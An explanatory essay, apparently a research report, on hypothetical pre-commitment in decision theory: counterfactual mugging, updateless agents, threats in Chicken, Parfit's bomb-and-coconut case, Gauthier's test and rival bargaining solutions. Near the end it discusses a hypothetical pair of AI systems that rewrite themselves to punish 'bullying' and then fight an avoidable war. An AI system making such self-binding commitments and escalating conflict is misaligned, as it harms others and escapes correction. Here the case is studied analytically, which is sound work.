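# Hypothetical pre-commitment and the problem of which present knowledge to keep

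## What hypothetical pre-commitment is and what it leaves undecided

Pre-commitment means binding oneself in advance to follow a course of action even when it no longer looks best. A drinker does this by handing the car keys to a friend before the party, and a country does it through a constitution that limits what later parliaments may enact. Thomas Schelling and Robert Strotz brought the idea into the study of strategic behaviour in unrelated articles of 1956.

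In hypothetical pre-commitment, an agent acts now as it would have bound itself to act earlier, although it never did. Some decision theories (general accounts of how an agent ought to choose) routinely recommend this. Since nobody made the earlier choice, somebody has to decide what the imagined chooser knew, and most of the difficulty is in deciding that.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken two drivers speed toward each other. A driver who swerves loses face, a driver who holds course while the other swerves wins, and if neither swerves both may die. Each would rather swerve than crash, so what each should do depends on what the other will do. Now suppose one of them pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view. That driver can no longer swerve. The other can only swerve or crash, and swerves. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019),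 in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, uses the thrown-out wheel to show how much an agent can gain by committing first, at least against an opponent who simply responds to whatever incentives it finds. (If both wheels go out at once, the gain turns into a crash.)

The trick works only if the driver thinks of it before the other car is too close and has a wheel that comes off. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) objects more generally that pre-commitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources, which makes it clumsy to rely on. One of the cases in that paper, Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, shows what happens to an agent who lacks the means to pre-commit. A woman driving through the desert finds a dying traveller and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her on arrival. Once in town, he would gain nothing by paying. She is very good at reading people and can see that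 he would reason this way, so she drives off without him. He would gladly have signed a binding contract, but he had no way to make one in the desert.

Hypothetical pre-commitment is attractive because the traveller would need no notary if he were the sort of person who pays anyway, on the grounds that he would have signed if he had been able to.

### A coin that has already landed

The standard test of hypothetical pre-commitment is a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 March 2009. The forum's reference entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, gives the usual version. It features a predictor, an agent that foresees another agent's policy and acts on that prediction. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation an agent might meet.

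The predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns about the game only after the toss, when Omega explains the rules, truthfully says that the coin came up tails, and asks for the money. Nesov also stipulated that Omega will never come back, so the agent cannot pay now in the hope of a better result next time.

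The agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before taking some body of evidence into account, gives heads and tails one half each. It has a decision to make only on tails, which leaves two policies to compare. Ex ante, that is, judged from before the relevant information arrived, they come out as follows:

Pay on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

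Then the agent learns that the coin landed tails. Updating means revising probabilities based on what one has observed or worked out, so an agent that updates raises its probability of tails from one half to one. Paying is now worth −100 dollars and refusing is worth nothing. The rules and the sums of money are the same as before, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in probability.

If the imagined earlier chooser gives tails a probability *p*, the paying policy is worth −100*p* + 10,000(1 − *p*) dollars. This is positive as long as *p* is below about 0.9901, so only a chooser who is almost sure of tails would refuse to commit. A chooser who thinks tails nine times as likely as heads would still commit to paying, for an expected 910 dollars, and at 99 per cent the commitment is worth exactly one dollar. Another post on the forum, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*,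 asks where the 0.5s in the usual calculation come from. This is a fair question, since the agent standing in front of Omega no longer believes them.

*Counterfactual Mugging* reports general agreement that an agent who can pre-commit to paying should do so, and that the dispute is only about an agent who did not. In a question posted there on 17 December 2019, Chris Leong argued that although the agent would have promised to pay, it made no promise, and anyone who wants it to act as though it had needs to give an argument. One reply was that an agent's way of deciding is defective if the agent would commit to one act beforehand but choose another without that commitment. Leong accepted this as a reason to adopt a policy of paying in future muggings, but not as settling the one already in progress. He asked his critics to imagine that Omega wanted the agent's hand instead of a banknote.

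Leong's resistance to paying Omega has some basis, because the case differs from the hitchhiker's. The traveller who pays in town is better off for being a payer, since he is alive. The agent who pays Omega on tails is 100 dollars poorer, and the benefit goes to a version of the agent that does not exist. But Leong helped devise a symmetrical variant without this difference. Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin falls, then pays 10,000 dollars if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides gains 9,900 dollars every time, while an agent that reasons only from the side it sees gets nothing. So an agent can miss out on real money by ignoring what it would have done in circumstances that did not arise. Paying in the original case goes further, because the agent gives up real money for the sake of those circumstances, and someone could accept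 the lesson of the variant while still refusing to pay there.

### Paying without a promise

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells the agent to pay. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by the prior and follows it whatever it later learns. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the step that matters as a change in what the agent compares: it ranks whole mappings from observations to actions, where older theories rank single actions. In symbols, the agent gives each policy π the value

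V(π) = Σ P(s) × U(s, π)

where *s* runs over the situations that the prior allows, P(s) is the prior probability of each, and U(s, π) is what the agent receives in *s* if π is its policy. It finds the policy with the highest value, looks up the situation it is actually in, and does what the policy prescribes there. U depends on the whole policy because a predictor may respond in one situation to what the agent would do in another. Omega does exactly that on heads.

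The agent can do all of this after the coin lands, without having heard of Omega before or agreed to any contract. It assigns a probability of one half to each side, calculates that paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars and refusing has an expected value of zero, and hands over the money.

According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), to act as it would ideally have pre-committed, an agent must both choose a decision rule instead of a decision and stop conditioning on what it has observed. Counterfactual mugging shows why neither change is enough alone. An agent that compares rules but has already updated on tails values the paying rule at −100 dollars, so it refuses to pay. An agent that keeps its even odds but considers the payment as an isolated act, with Omega's behaviour on heads already fixed, expects to lose 50 dollars on average and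 gain nothing, so it also refuses.

The formula contains P but doesn't specify where P comes from. This does no harm for a coin toss in a story, because the story supplies the number. Verbal statements of the theory tend to omit the source of P too, sometimes in a way that would make the advice wrong if taken literally. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) says that an updateless theory recommends choices to which one's past self would agree to commit, if that self "had access to all of the information one has in the present". That information includes the fact that the coin landed tails, and a past self who knew this would set *p* at one and commit to refusing. The paper plainly means something else, since the agent in its example follows through on the commitment, but the wording shows how easy it is to give the imagined past self present knowledge by mistake.

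### The exchange that poses the problem

The gap appeared in the comments under Kokotajlo's essay, which warns that agents may rush to commit before they have thought enough. Near the end of the essay, Kokotajlo says he once resolved to be updateless from then on and is now glad that he could not bind himself. When a commenter asked why, he answered tentatively ("I'm not sure") that every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led to some disastrous behaviour, and that he would sooner trust the commitments evolution had built into him.

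The commenter thought this misread the theory. They compared being updateless to travelling back in logical time, the order in which an agent works things out rather than clock time, so the agent doesn't have to make commitments early in life, when it is less clever. Suppose the agent is blackmailed and realises it would have pre-committed to a particular response if it had considered this sort of situation beforehand with its current intelligence. In the commenter's view, it should give that response now. The only commitment it might need is to reason this way, and the commenter doubted even that, because an agent that always acts as an updateless agent would act is already updateless.

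Kokotajlo replied that the hypothetical was hard to specify. A person's current intelligence includes a lot of accumulated wisdom, such as the knowledge that this sort of situation has happened and is likely to happen. Keeping all of it shapes the imagined commitment, while removing some raises the question he asked: "What parts of your mind do we cut out, to construct the hypothetical?"

He said that if the hypothetical keeps too much of the agent's present knowledge, it becomes "toothless", because an agent that already knows people are likely to threaten it will commit to giving in, and so people will bully it. If it keeps too little, the agent will too often commit itself to things that are stupid in retrospect. He recalled hearing of various ways to decide what to keep, none of which had solved the problem, though he added that he had not thought about it for a while. His recollection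 in a comment thread doesn't show whether the problem can be solved, but his description of the two errors a solution has to avoid is precise enough to work with. In this report, "kept knowledge" means the part of the agent's present knowledge that goes into the imagined earlier choice.

### What "current intelligence" might cover

The commenter's phrase can refer to at least three things, and people seldom say which they mean. It can mean reasoning skill, such as the ability to compute an expected value or to notice that a predictor responds to policies. It can mean general knowledge of the world, such as how often people carry out threats or how common predictors are. Or it can include knowledge of the present situation, such as the fact that this coin landed tails.

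The agent must keep its reasoning skill, because the proposal was meant to spare it from living by the commitments of its less clever self. It must set aside its knowledge of how this particular coin fell, or it will refuse Omega. Whether it should keep its general knowledge is less clear, and another variant from the forum shows why this matters. In this variant, a box contains either Omega, with its coin, or a rival predictor called No-mega. No-mega asks for nothing, but pays 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega on tails and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If the chance of No-mega is *q*, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − *q*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*q* dollars. Paying is the better policy only while *q* is below about 0.33. An agent therefore cannot work out what it would have committed to without some general belief about which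 predictor such boxes tend to contain.

An agent could follow a rule that keeps skill and general knowledge and removes the facts of the case at hand, but the rule leaves unclear what to keep when those facts teach the agent something general. Suppose nobody has written the odds on the box, and the agent starts out thinking the two predictors equally likely. By that prior, refusing is worth 5,000 dollars and paying 2,475. The agent opens the box, meets Omega on tails, and concludes from the meeting that boxes of this kind hold Omega nine times in ten. By the revised odds, paying is worth 4,455 dollars and refusing 1,000. The rule removes the fact that this box held Omega. If the agent keeps the lesson it drew from that fact, it pays, and if it removes the lesson too, it refuses. Kokotajlo's reply has the same problem, because it lists the knowledge that a situation has happened alongside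 the knowledge that such situations are likely, and people mostly learn the second from the first.

Skill and knowledge are also hard to separate. An agent that thinks hard about a game reaches conclusions, some of them about what its opponents will do. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), a later proposal for agents who come to think of new possibilities, Kokotajlo considered discarding everything one has observed while keeping everything one has worked out by reasoning. He suspected that the original problem would return among the conclusions of reasoning, and he was not sure that evidence from observation and evidence from reasoning are really distinct.

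### Where the tree starts

The commenter answered Kokotajlo by describing a life as a tree that branches at every observation that could have turned out differently and every decision that could have gone another way. Ideally the agent would analyse the whole tree in advance and choose the best commitment for each point. That is far too much work, so the agent waits to see which branch it is on, and only then works out what the full analysis would have prescribed for that branch, taking into account anyone who might have predicted its behaviour. The commenter conceded that even this is usually too much work, and that people rely on rules of thumb from experience instead. They lose some bargaining power but gain a good deal of speed, which the commenter thought was a good trade.

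This account of when the thinking can take place is hard to fault. The mugging is a small tree with one fork for the coin, and an agent on the tails branch can look back to the fork and see that paying had an expected value of 4,950 dollars there. But this only works if the tree includes the fork. A tree that starts just after the coin lands has no heads branch, so paying is a loss. The commenter places forks wherever something could have been different "from your point of view of prior knowledge", which leaves open Kokotajlo's question of which knowledge counts as prior.

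A real person has no obvious point at which to start the tree. If it starts at birth, everything is still open, but a newborn has no meaningful probabilities and no concept of a predictor. If it starts this morning, the person can assign sensible probabilities to the branches, but those probabilities already reflect every bully the person has ever met. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also observes that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. That condition holds in the textbook setting, where the prior contains every possibility. A person who had never imagined anything like Omega until it appeared has no earlier fork in the tree to return to, and must first decide what odds their younger self would have given it.

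## An agent facing a threat who keeps too much knowledge

Kokotajlo warned that an agent who keeps too much knowledge will give way and attract bullies. *Open-minded updatelessness* contains a version of Chicken small enough to test this by hand, in which Alice's opponent is a predictor. The predictor moves first and either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. Alice sees the move, then makes the same choice. Her best outcome, worth 0, is to dare after the predictor has swerved. If she swerves after the predictor dares, she loses 1. If both dare, they crash and she loses 10.

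There are two types of predictor, and Alice cannot tell which one she has met. A normal predictor foresees her whole policy and makes its own best reply, so it dares if she would swerve and swerves if she would dare. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever her policy is. The label covers more than madness. Macé, Clifton and Kollin also count as crazy any predictor who dares by mistake, or because it wrongly expects Alice to swerve. In this version of the game she knows from the start that both types exist. (An Alice who had never imagined the crazy type would face a further problem, which comes later.)

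We compare two policies for Alice, standing firm and giving way. Under both, she dares if the predictor swerves. If the predictor dares, she also dares under the first policy but swerves under the second. Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

Standing firm: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

Giving way: (1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × (−1) = −1

If Alice stands firm, she loses nothing to normal predictors, who foresee this and swerve, but she loses 10 in a crash with every crazy one. If she gives way, she loses 1 to every predictor, because both types dare her. She should therefore stand firm only if *p* is below 1/10, the loss from giving way divided by the loss from a crash. If she lost 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, she should give way whenever more than one predictor in a thousand was crazy.

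### Treating the dare as settled

Suppose the predictor has just dared, and Alice asks what she would have committed herself to beforehand. The answer depends on what she lets the imagined earlier Alice know. If the earlier Alice knows that the predictor dares, and treats this as fixed whatever she commits to, she compares a loss of 1 from swerving with a loss of 10 from standing firm, and commits to swerving. The value of *p* doesn't affect this comparison, so she would swerve even if only one predictor in a thousand were crazy, although at those odds standing firm has an expected loss of only 0.01 and swerving loses 1.

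Normal predictors can foresee this reasoning, so they all dare. Alice then faces a dare in every game, and each time she consults her imagined earlier self, she gets the same advice she would have reached by looking at the oncoming car. This is the failure Kokotajlo called toothless. The imagined chooser already knows the one fact that makes committing look pointless.

Alice resembles the agent who refuses to pay Omega after seeing tails. Paying Omega benefits the agent only if the coin lands heads, and standing firm benefits Alice only in games where the predictor swerves and she has nothing difficult to decide. But the coin would have landed tails whatever the agent's policy was, whereas a normal predictor would not have dared Alice if she had been firm. An earlier Alice who takes the dare as given has therefore misunderstood the game she is choosing a policy for.

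Alice might instead use the dare only as evidence about which type of predictor she faces. What she can infer from it then depends on her policy. If she is firm, a dare proves that the predictor is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. If she gives way, she learns nothing from a dare, since both types dare her. This still doesn't keep her firm, because a firm Alice who sees a dare knows for certain that driving on means a crash, and if she decides again using that knowledge, she swerves. Firmness changes what she does only in games where she can see that it will lose her 10.

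### Keeping an estimate of the odds

The obvious fix is for Alice to imagine an earlier self who doesn't know about this predictor's dare but does know how common crazy predictors are.

If her estimate is 5 per cent, standing firm has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for giving way, so she commits to standing firm. If her estimate is 30 per cent, the expected loss from standing firm is 3, so she commits to giving way. She reasons the same way in both cases, so her choice changes only because of what she has learned about the world.

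This version gives Alice some ability to resist a threat. At 5 per cent, she drives on after a real dare and accepts the crash, which the Alice who took the dare as settled would never do. But her resolve now depends on that figure, so it matters a good deal how she arrived at it.

### What a record of past threats measures

The natural way for Alice to estimate *p* is to count how often somebody dared her in her past games. But that count depends partly on what the predictors in those games expected her to do.

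Let *g* be the share of past games in which predictors expected her to give way, and assume that she bore their expectations out, so that nobody dared by mistake. In those games both types dared. In the rest only the crazy ones did. The share of games in which she met a dare is therefore

*f* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *p*

If Alice has always stood firm, *g* is zero and *f* equals *p*, so counting works. If she has always given way, *g* and *f* are both one, whatever the value of *p*, and she has met nothing but dares. If she then takes the frequency of dares as the frequency of crazy predictors, she concludes that all predictors are crazy and that she was wise to give way every time.

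Even a slight tendency to give way can start this process. Suppose 5 per cent of predictors are crazy, and that in six of Alice's last hundred games the predictor correctly expected her to give way. She will have faced those six dares plus about five from crazy predictors in the other 94 games, nearly eleven in total. A naive reading of this record puts *p* just above the threshold, so she decides to give way from now on. Normal predictors notice, everyone dares her, and her count climbs towards a hundred dares per hundred games. Another driver on the same roads who had never given way would have faced only about five dares and would keep standing firm. Both drivers have counted correctly, and later experience will support the policy each chose.

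If Alice knows *g*, she can correct for this by rearranging the formula to *p* = (*f* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). In the example, this gives 5 per cent again. But if she has always given way, the formula divides zero by zero, because her record contains no information about *p*. She would have to find out how often predictors dare people with a settled reputation for standing firm, and hope that those people meet the same mix of predictors as she does.

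Kokotajlo's description of the toothless failure does not distinguish *f*, the likelihood of a threat, from *p*, the chance that the other party will threaten regardless of the agent's policy. His example of too much knowledge was an agent who knows that people are likely to threaten it; that is, it knows *f* is high. But the decision depends on *p*, which can be low even when *f* is high, because an agent can face constant threats in a world where hardly anyone would threaten a person known to resist.

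### Is giving way at 30 per cent a mistake?

Now suppose the estimate is sound. Alice has studied how predictors treat people who never give way, and 30 per cent of predictors dare them anyway. She gives way, and they all dare her. It isn't obvious that she has done anything wrong.

Alice's policy is defensible because it is the best one available by an accurate prior. She would also have chosen it if she had known the right figure and thought the matter through before meeting any predictors. Macé, Clifton and Kollin make a similar argument about an Alice who learns of crazy predictors only during the game. They argue that if she endorses her revised prior and will not accept a policy that is worse ex ante, she has to accept that normal predictors may sometimes take advantage of her. In their view, an agent who refuses to revise a policy wherever doing so would leave it open to exploitation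 gives too much weight to not being exploited. The same reasoning applies to an Alice who knew about both types from the start. If she stood firm, she would avoid the normal predictors' dares, but she would lose 2 more per game on average.

Kokotajlo would call this Alice a coward. Of every 100 dares she meets, 70 come from normal predictors who would have swerved for a firmer driver, so she loses 70 of every 100 points to opponents who dared only because they knew it would work. The calculation in her favour also assumes that she plays the same number of games whatever her policy is, but outside the model, people who give way tend to attract more threats.

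To put figures on that last complaint, suppose that a reputation for giving way brings Alice *k* times as many games as a reputation for firmness, with the same mix of predictors. For every game the firm Alice would have played, she loses 3 by being firm and *k* by giving way. Giving way is still the better policy if it doubles the number of confrontations, but it becomes the worse one if it more than triples them. So the critic may well be right about real bullies. But the earlier Alice needed to know how her policy affects the number of people who confront her, and she did not. Fixing this failure requires giving her more knowledge, whereas fixing the toothless failure required giving her less.

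If the supply of opponents is fixed and *p* is accurate, giving way looks like the correct response to an unpleasant choice, or at least the better of the two simple policies. Alice might also give way only some of the time, much as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes for unfair offers. The word "toothless" better fits an agent that gives way because of facts its own readiness to give way has produced, such as a dare from a normal predictor or a long record of dares.

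### The bomb and the coconut

Even with an accurate estimate, Alice will sometimes crash. If the chance that the other driver won't turn is 5 per cent, she ought to stand firm, and in one game in twenty she will be driving at a car that is certain not to turn. Moral philosophers have long asked whether someone in her position should go through with it, and their best-known example is about threats.

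In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls "I shall do X unless you do Y" a threat if doing X would be worse for both parties, and a warning if it would be worse only for the person who hears it. He imagines people who are transparent, meaning that they cannot deceive one another, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Anyone among them who could become a "threat-fulfiller", a person who always carries out threats, would gain a great deal, since the others would believe the threats and give in. The others could protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who disregard threats even when doing so will be worse for them, because a threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten someone who will clearly ignore the threat.

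In Parfit's example, two such people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. Killing the threat-fulfiller would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. His only constraint is that he must leave the slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. The slave then visibly makes himself a threat-ignorer and comes to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. Doing this carries some risk, but it is rational because it almost certainly ends his slavery.

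Then, by bad luck, the bomber forgets for a moment that the former slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the former slave has just picked. The former slave knows that the bomber always carries out his threats, but he refuses anyway, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit holds that the refusal was irrational, because it cannot be rational to ignore a threat when one knows that doing so will be disastrous for oneself and better for no one. The man himself may not be irrational, since he had good reason to acquire the belief he acted on, and Parfit calls him "rationally irrational". Parfit concludes that we should reject the principle, which many people find natural, that an act is rational if it is rational to make oneself believe that the act is rational.

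The forgetful bomber is a crazy predictor in the sense that matters to Alice, because he makes his threats by mistake. The threat-ignorer would do no better on this island with a policy of ignoring threats except where ignoring them would be fatal. Every threat the bomber makes is a threat to kill them both, so the exception would cover all of them and the man would be a slave again.

Parfit judges the disposition by what the slave could foresee when he acquired it, and the refusal by everything he knows once the bomber has spoken. On this view the slave keeps all his knowledge when he acts, so nobody needs to decide what to exclude. But the two verdicts then differ, and hypothetical pre-commitment works only if they agree. It goes from "I would have bound myself to refuse" to "I should refuse now", and if Parfit is right, that step fails even for someone who really did bind himself.

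### Gauthier's test

The philosopher David Gauthier had argued for years that it can be rational to keep a costly commitment. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argues against an unnamed objector who holds that it is rational to acquire such commitments but irrational to act on them. He concedes in a footnote that the objector "might be Derek Parfit", but he leaves the details of Parfit's chapter to another essay and does not discuss the coconut in this one.

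Gauthier's main example is a pair of farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's the week after. Each does better if they bring in both harvests together. But once the first farmer has been helped, he gains nothing by helping in return, especially since he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. If he decides what to do by considering only what lies ahead, he cannot sincerely promise to help. His neighbour can tell, so both harvest alone. Gauthier thinks there is something wrong with an account of rationality if reasoning well by its standards leaves people worse off in this way. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how a person's life goes, including the agreements it makes possible.

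That leads to a test which the agent applies when the time comes to act. The agent compares two expectations:

- how well life will go if it now does the best thing compatible with its commitment;
- how well life would have gone if it had never made a commitment of that kind.

The agent should keep the commitment if doing so comes out at least as well as never having made it. Otherwise, Gauthier calls the commitment foolish, and the agent is free to do whatever is now best.

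When the agent applies this test, it may use everything it knows, including how the plan has turned out. But the farmer, with the harvest already in the barn, may not weigh keeping his promise against breaking it. He may only ask whether he is better off than if he had promised nothing. He is, so he helps. Parfit's hitchhiker pays for the same reason. Gauthier also applies the test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay a million dollars at midnight to anyone who sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning that causes a day's illness. By morning the scholar has either paid or not, and drinking can't change that. Gauthier's agent still drinks, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

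So an agent can know exactly how things stand and still keep a commitment that he would now do better to break. This improves on the Alice who takes the dare as settled. But it works only where the agent is still better off than if he had made no commitment, and Gauthier gives an example in which he is not. Suppose that exchanging help is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, and that going without help is worth 5. An unconditional promise is then worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 in advance, which is more than 5. If his luck is bad, however, keeping the promise leaves him with 0, where making no promise would have left him with 5, so by the test he should break it. His neighbour expects this. She has 9 if she keeps to herself, and a promise that holds only in good luck is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her, so she declines to help. The farmer ends up with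 5 because she knows he would use what he learns about his luck to decide whether to keep the promise.

Omega's coin is bad luck of the same kind, so an agent using Gauthier's test refuses to pay on tails.

Gauthier had once defended a remedy in which the agent asks only whether the commitment was reasonable given what was known when she made it, and carries it out if so. This would save the farmer's bargain, and it is close to what an updateless agent does. Gauthier had used it to argue that nuclear retaliation could be rational if threatening it had been rational. By 1994 he had changed his mind. He argued that someone whose threat has failed has learned that making it was not to her advantage, and that if she carries it out anyway, she acts "in direct disregard of this new knowledge".

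Without the remedy, a rational agent could hardly ever threaten sincerely, because carrying out a threat that has failed nearly always leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier softens this by letting the agent test whole policies. A firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices may lose money on a particular retaliation and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy, in which case it should retaliate. But an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who had to carry it out, fails even this test, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

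### How much hindsight to allow

Gauthier mentions resistance to threats only in passing, as perhaps the rational response to a threatener. But his test of policies can be applied to the island, with a peculiar result. Suppose that the slave has forty years to live, that a free year is worth 10 to him and a year of slavery 1, and that the bomber makes his threat some years after the slave has changed. If the man refuses and dies, his life since the change has been worth 10 for each free year. If he had never changed, his forty years of slavery would have been worth 40. By the test, he should therefore refuse only if he has already had at least four free years. A bomber who can see how he reasons will repeat the threat on the first morning, when the man will still give in. If a year of slavery were worth only a thousandth of a free one, about two weeks of freedom would be enough, but the man's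 resistance would still become credible only after it had already worked for that long.

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) recounts an exchange in which Parfit and Gauthier considered how much hindsight to allow the agent in this example. At first Gauthier allowed none. He held that if someone acquired a disposition because he reasonably expected it to make his life go better, it was rational for him to act on it, so the threat-ignorer was right to refuse and die. Later Gauthier let the agent consider how the disposition had affected his life as a whole. The man can then see that becoming a threat-ignorer has been a disaster, and may hand over the coconut.

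Parfit changes the story to challenge Gauthier's revised view. Suppose the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. The disposition has been worth having over his whole life, so on Gauthier's view he should still refuse and die. It is hard to see why he should die for a disposition merely because it once saved him.

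Gauthier could avoid this by allowing even more hindsight, so that the agent asks only whether the disposition is good for him at the time of acting. The man then gives up the coconut and goes home. But Parfit points out that, on this view, a person should break a promise when he can do so quickly and in secret, because at that moment he is better off without the disposition to keep it. A hitchhiker who reasoned this way would never have got his lift.

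Each time the agent is allowed more hindsight, it avoids some pointless loss but also loses some commitment worth having. Gauthier can reply that an account of rationality is a poor one if it implies that rational people must trick themselves to prosper. Parfit doesn't think a view about rationality is better supported because it is useful. He borrows Gauthier's demon, which rewards people for holding particular beliefs about rationality, and has it reward the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. This belief would be false even though people would benefit from holding it.

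That objection seems right as far as it goes, but Parfit's position gives little help to an agent who has not yet committed to anything. He can tell people to acquire useful dispositions and accept occasional irrational acts for the sake of the benefits. The slave changed himself in this way before the bomber spoke, and his new disposition led him to refuse. Someone who relies on hypothetical pre-commitment has made no such change, so when the threat arrives she has only her reasoning to go on. If she may use everything she now knows in that reasoning, she will hand over the coconut.

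## Two agents who commit with too little knowledge

If an agent gives way because it knows too much, the natural remedy is to let its imagined earlier self know less. Kokotajlo warned that this leads to commitments that look stupid in retrospect, and *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and learn about each other. They go to war, and neither can back down.

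Both AIs here actually bind themselves, but an agent that only imagines what it would have committed to can imagine the same commitments, and will then fight the same war.

### Dividing the fuel

*Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) describes a bargaining problem by the set of payoff pairs that two parties could reach together and a disagreement point, the payoffs they receive if they don't agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from the set in every bargaining problem.

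The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the pair of payoffs with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient pair that gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain, which is the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than disagreement.

Suppose the two AIs have to share a stock of fuel. Call the one with the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard K and the one with the Nash standard N. K can use all the fuel, and its payoff rises steadily from 0 to 10 with its share. N has no use for more than half, so its payoff reaches 10 at half the stock and stays there. If they don't agree, both get 0. With K's payoff written first, the possible pairs fill the shape with corners (0,0), (0,10), (5,10) and (10,0). (The example adapts one about broccoli by the economist Barry Nalebuff,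 in which Bea wants the whole serving and Abe is full after two-thirds.)

Once K has more than half the fuel, every further point for K costs N two points, so N's payoff is 20 − 2*k*, where *k* is K's payoff. The solutions are then easy to find:

Nash: *k* × (20 − 2*k*) is largest at *k* = 5, which gives (5, 10)

Kalai-Smorodinsky: *k* = 20 − 2*k*, so *k* = 20/3, which gives about (6.67, 6.67)

Under the Nash solution, K and N each take half the fuel. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, K takes two-thirds and N takes one-third, because each could have had at most 10 and this split gives both the same fraction of that maximum.

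When they meet, K asks for 6.67 and N asks for 10. K's demand would take two-thirds of the fuel and N's would take half, so they can't both be met. Each is a bully by the other's standard, since N's standard entitles K to only 5 and K's entitles N to only 6.67. Each then punishes the other as it resolved to do, and they get nothing, or less than nothing if the punishment does damage. Yet K would have lost only 1.67 by accepting N's terms, and N only 3.33 by accepting K's.

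The war depends on which AI holds which standard. If they swapped standards, K would ask for 5 and N for 6.67, and they would have a sixth of the fuel left over.

### Why neither standard is silly

Each AI has a respectable argument for its view of fairness. Both solutions waste nothing, treat the parties alike when their positions are alike, and don't depend on the scale used to measure each party's payoff. They share these three axioms but differ over a fourth.

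N can appeal to Nash's fourth axiom, that removing options nobody chose should not change the result. If N could use all the fuel, with a payoff of up to 20, the set of possible payoffs would be a triangle with corners (0,0), (0,20) and (10,0), and both solutions would give (5,10). Because N can't use all the fuel, only the outcomes where it gets more than 10 are removed. (5,10) is still available, so N can ask why it should now get less.

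Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced this axiom with the rule that nobody should lose when the set of possible outcomes grows and each party's best outcome stays the same. The Nash solution can break this rule. Suppose K and N discover a way to reach (10,7). The Nash solution moves from (5,10) to (10,7), so N loses 3 even though every old outcome is still possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from 6.67 each to about 8.13 each.

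The disagreement doesn't require an oddly shaped bargaining problem either. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two agents divide a pie. One is risk-neutral, and the other's utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the risk-neutral agent about 0.667 of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 0.618. If each agent insisted on the solution that favoured it, they would dispute about 5 per cent of the pie.

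People who already know what is at stake may also choose principles that suit them. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls negotiating over savings of $5 million with a firm 2,000 times the size of his own. The larger firm asked for 80 per cent, arguing that money mattered so little to it that it needed a bigger share to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger firm, it could easily give up 80 per cent. The larger firm eventually bought the smaller one and the two sides shared a larger gain, an option unavailable to agents who have committed themselves to punishing.

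Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, produced a small version of the quarrel experimentally. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose between B and S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they differ, neither gets anything. A player who wants the largest total favours B, while one who cares most about the worse-off player favours S. The researchers trained learning agents separately and then paired them, both in this game and in a more complicated one where agents collect coins on a grid. In both games, performance fell slightly when the paired agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones. One agent in the coin game cooperated until it detected cheating. It classified some of its partner's moves as cheating and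 punished them, although the partner was following its own impartial standard.

The agents in these experiments got their standards from training and didn't rush to commit to gain an advantage. The results therefore support Kokotajlo's claim that agents with different ideas of fairness can end up punishing each other, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would rush into such commitments.

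Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could follow several standards and switch when a partner seemed to be following another. Pairs did much better if they had at least one standard in common. But a flexible agent facing a partner that would accept only one standard ended up following that one, so an agent might want to commit to a single standard. If N were willing to accept either solution and K only its own, N would get 6.67 every time.

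### The commitment race

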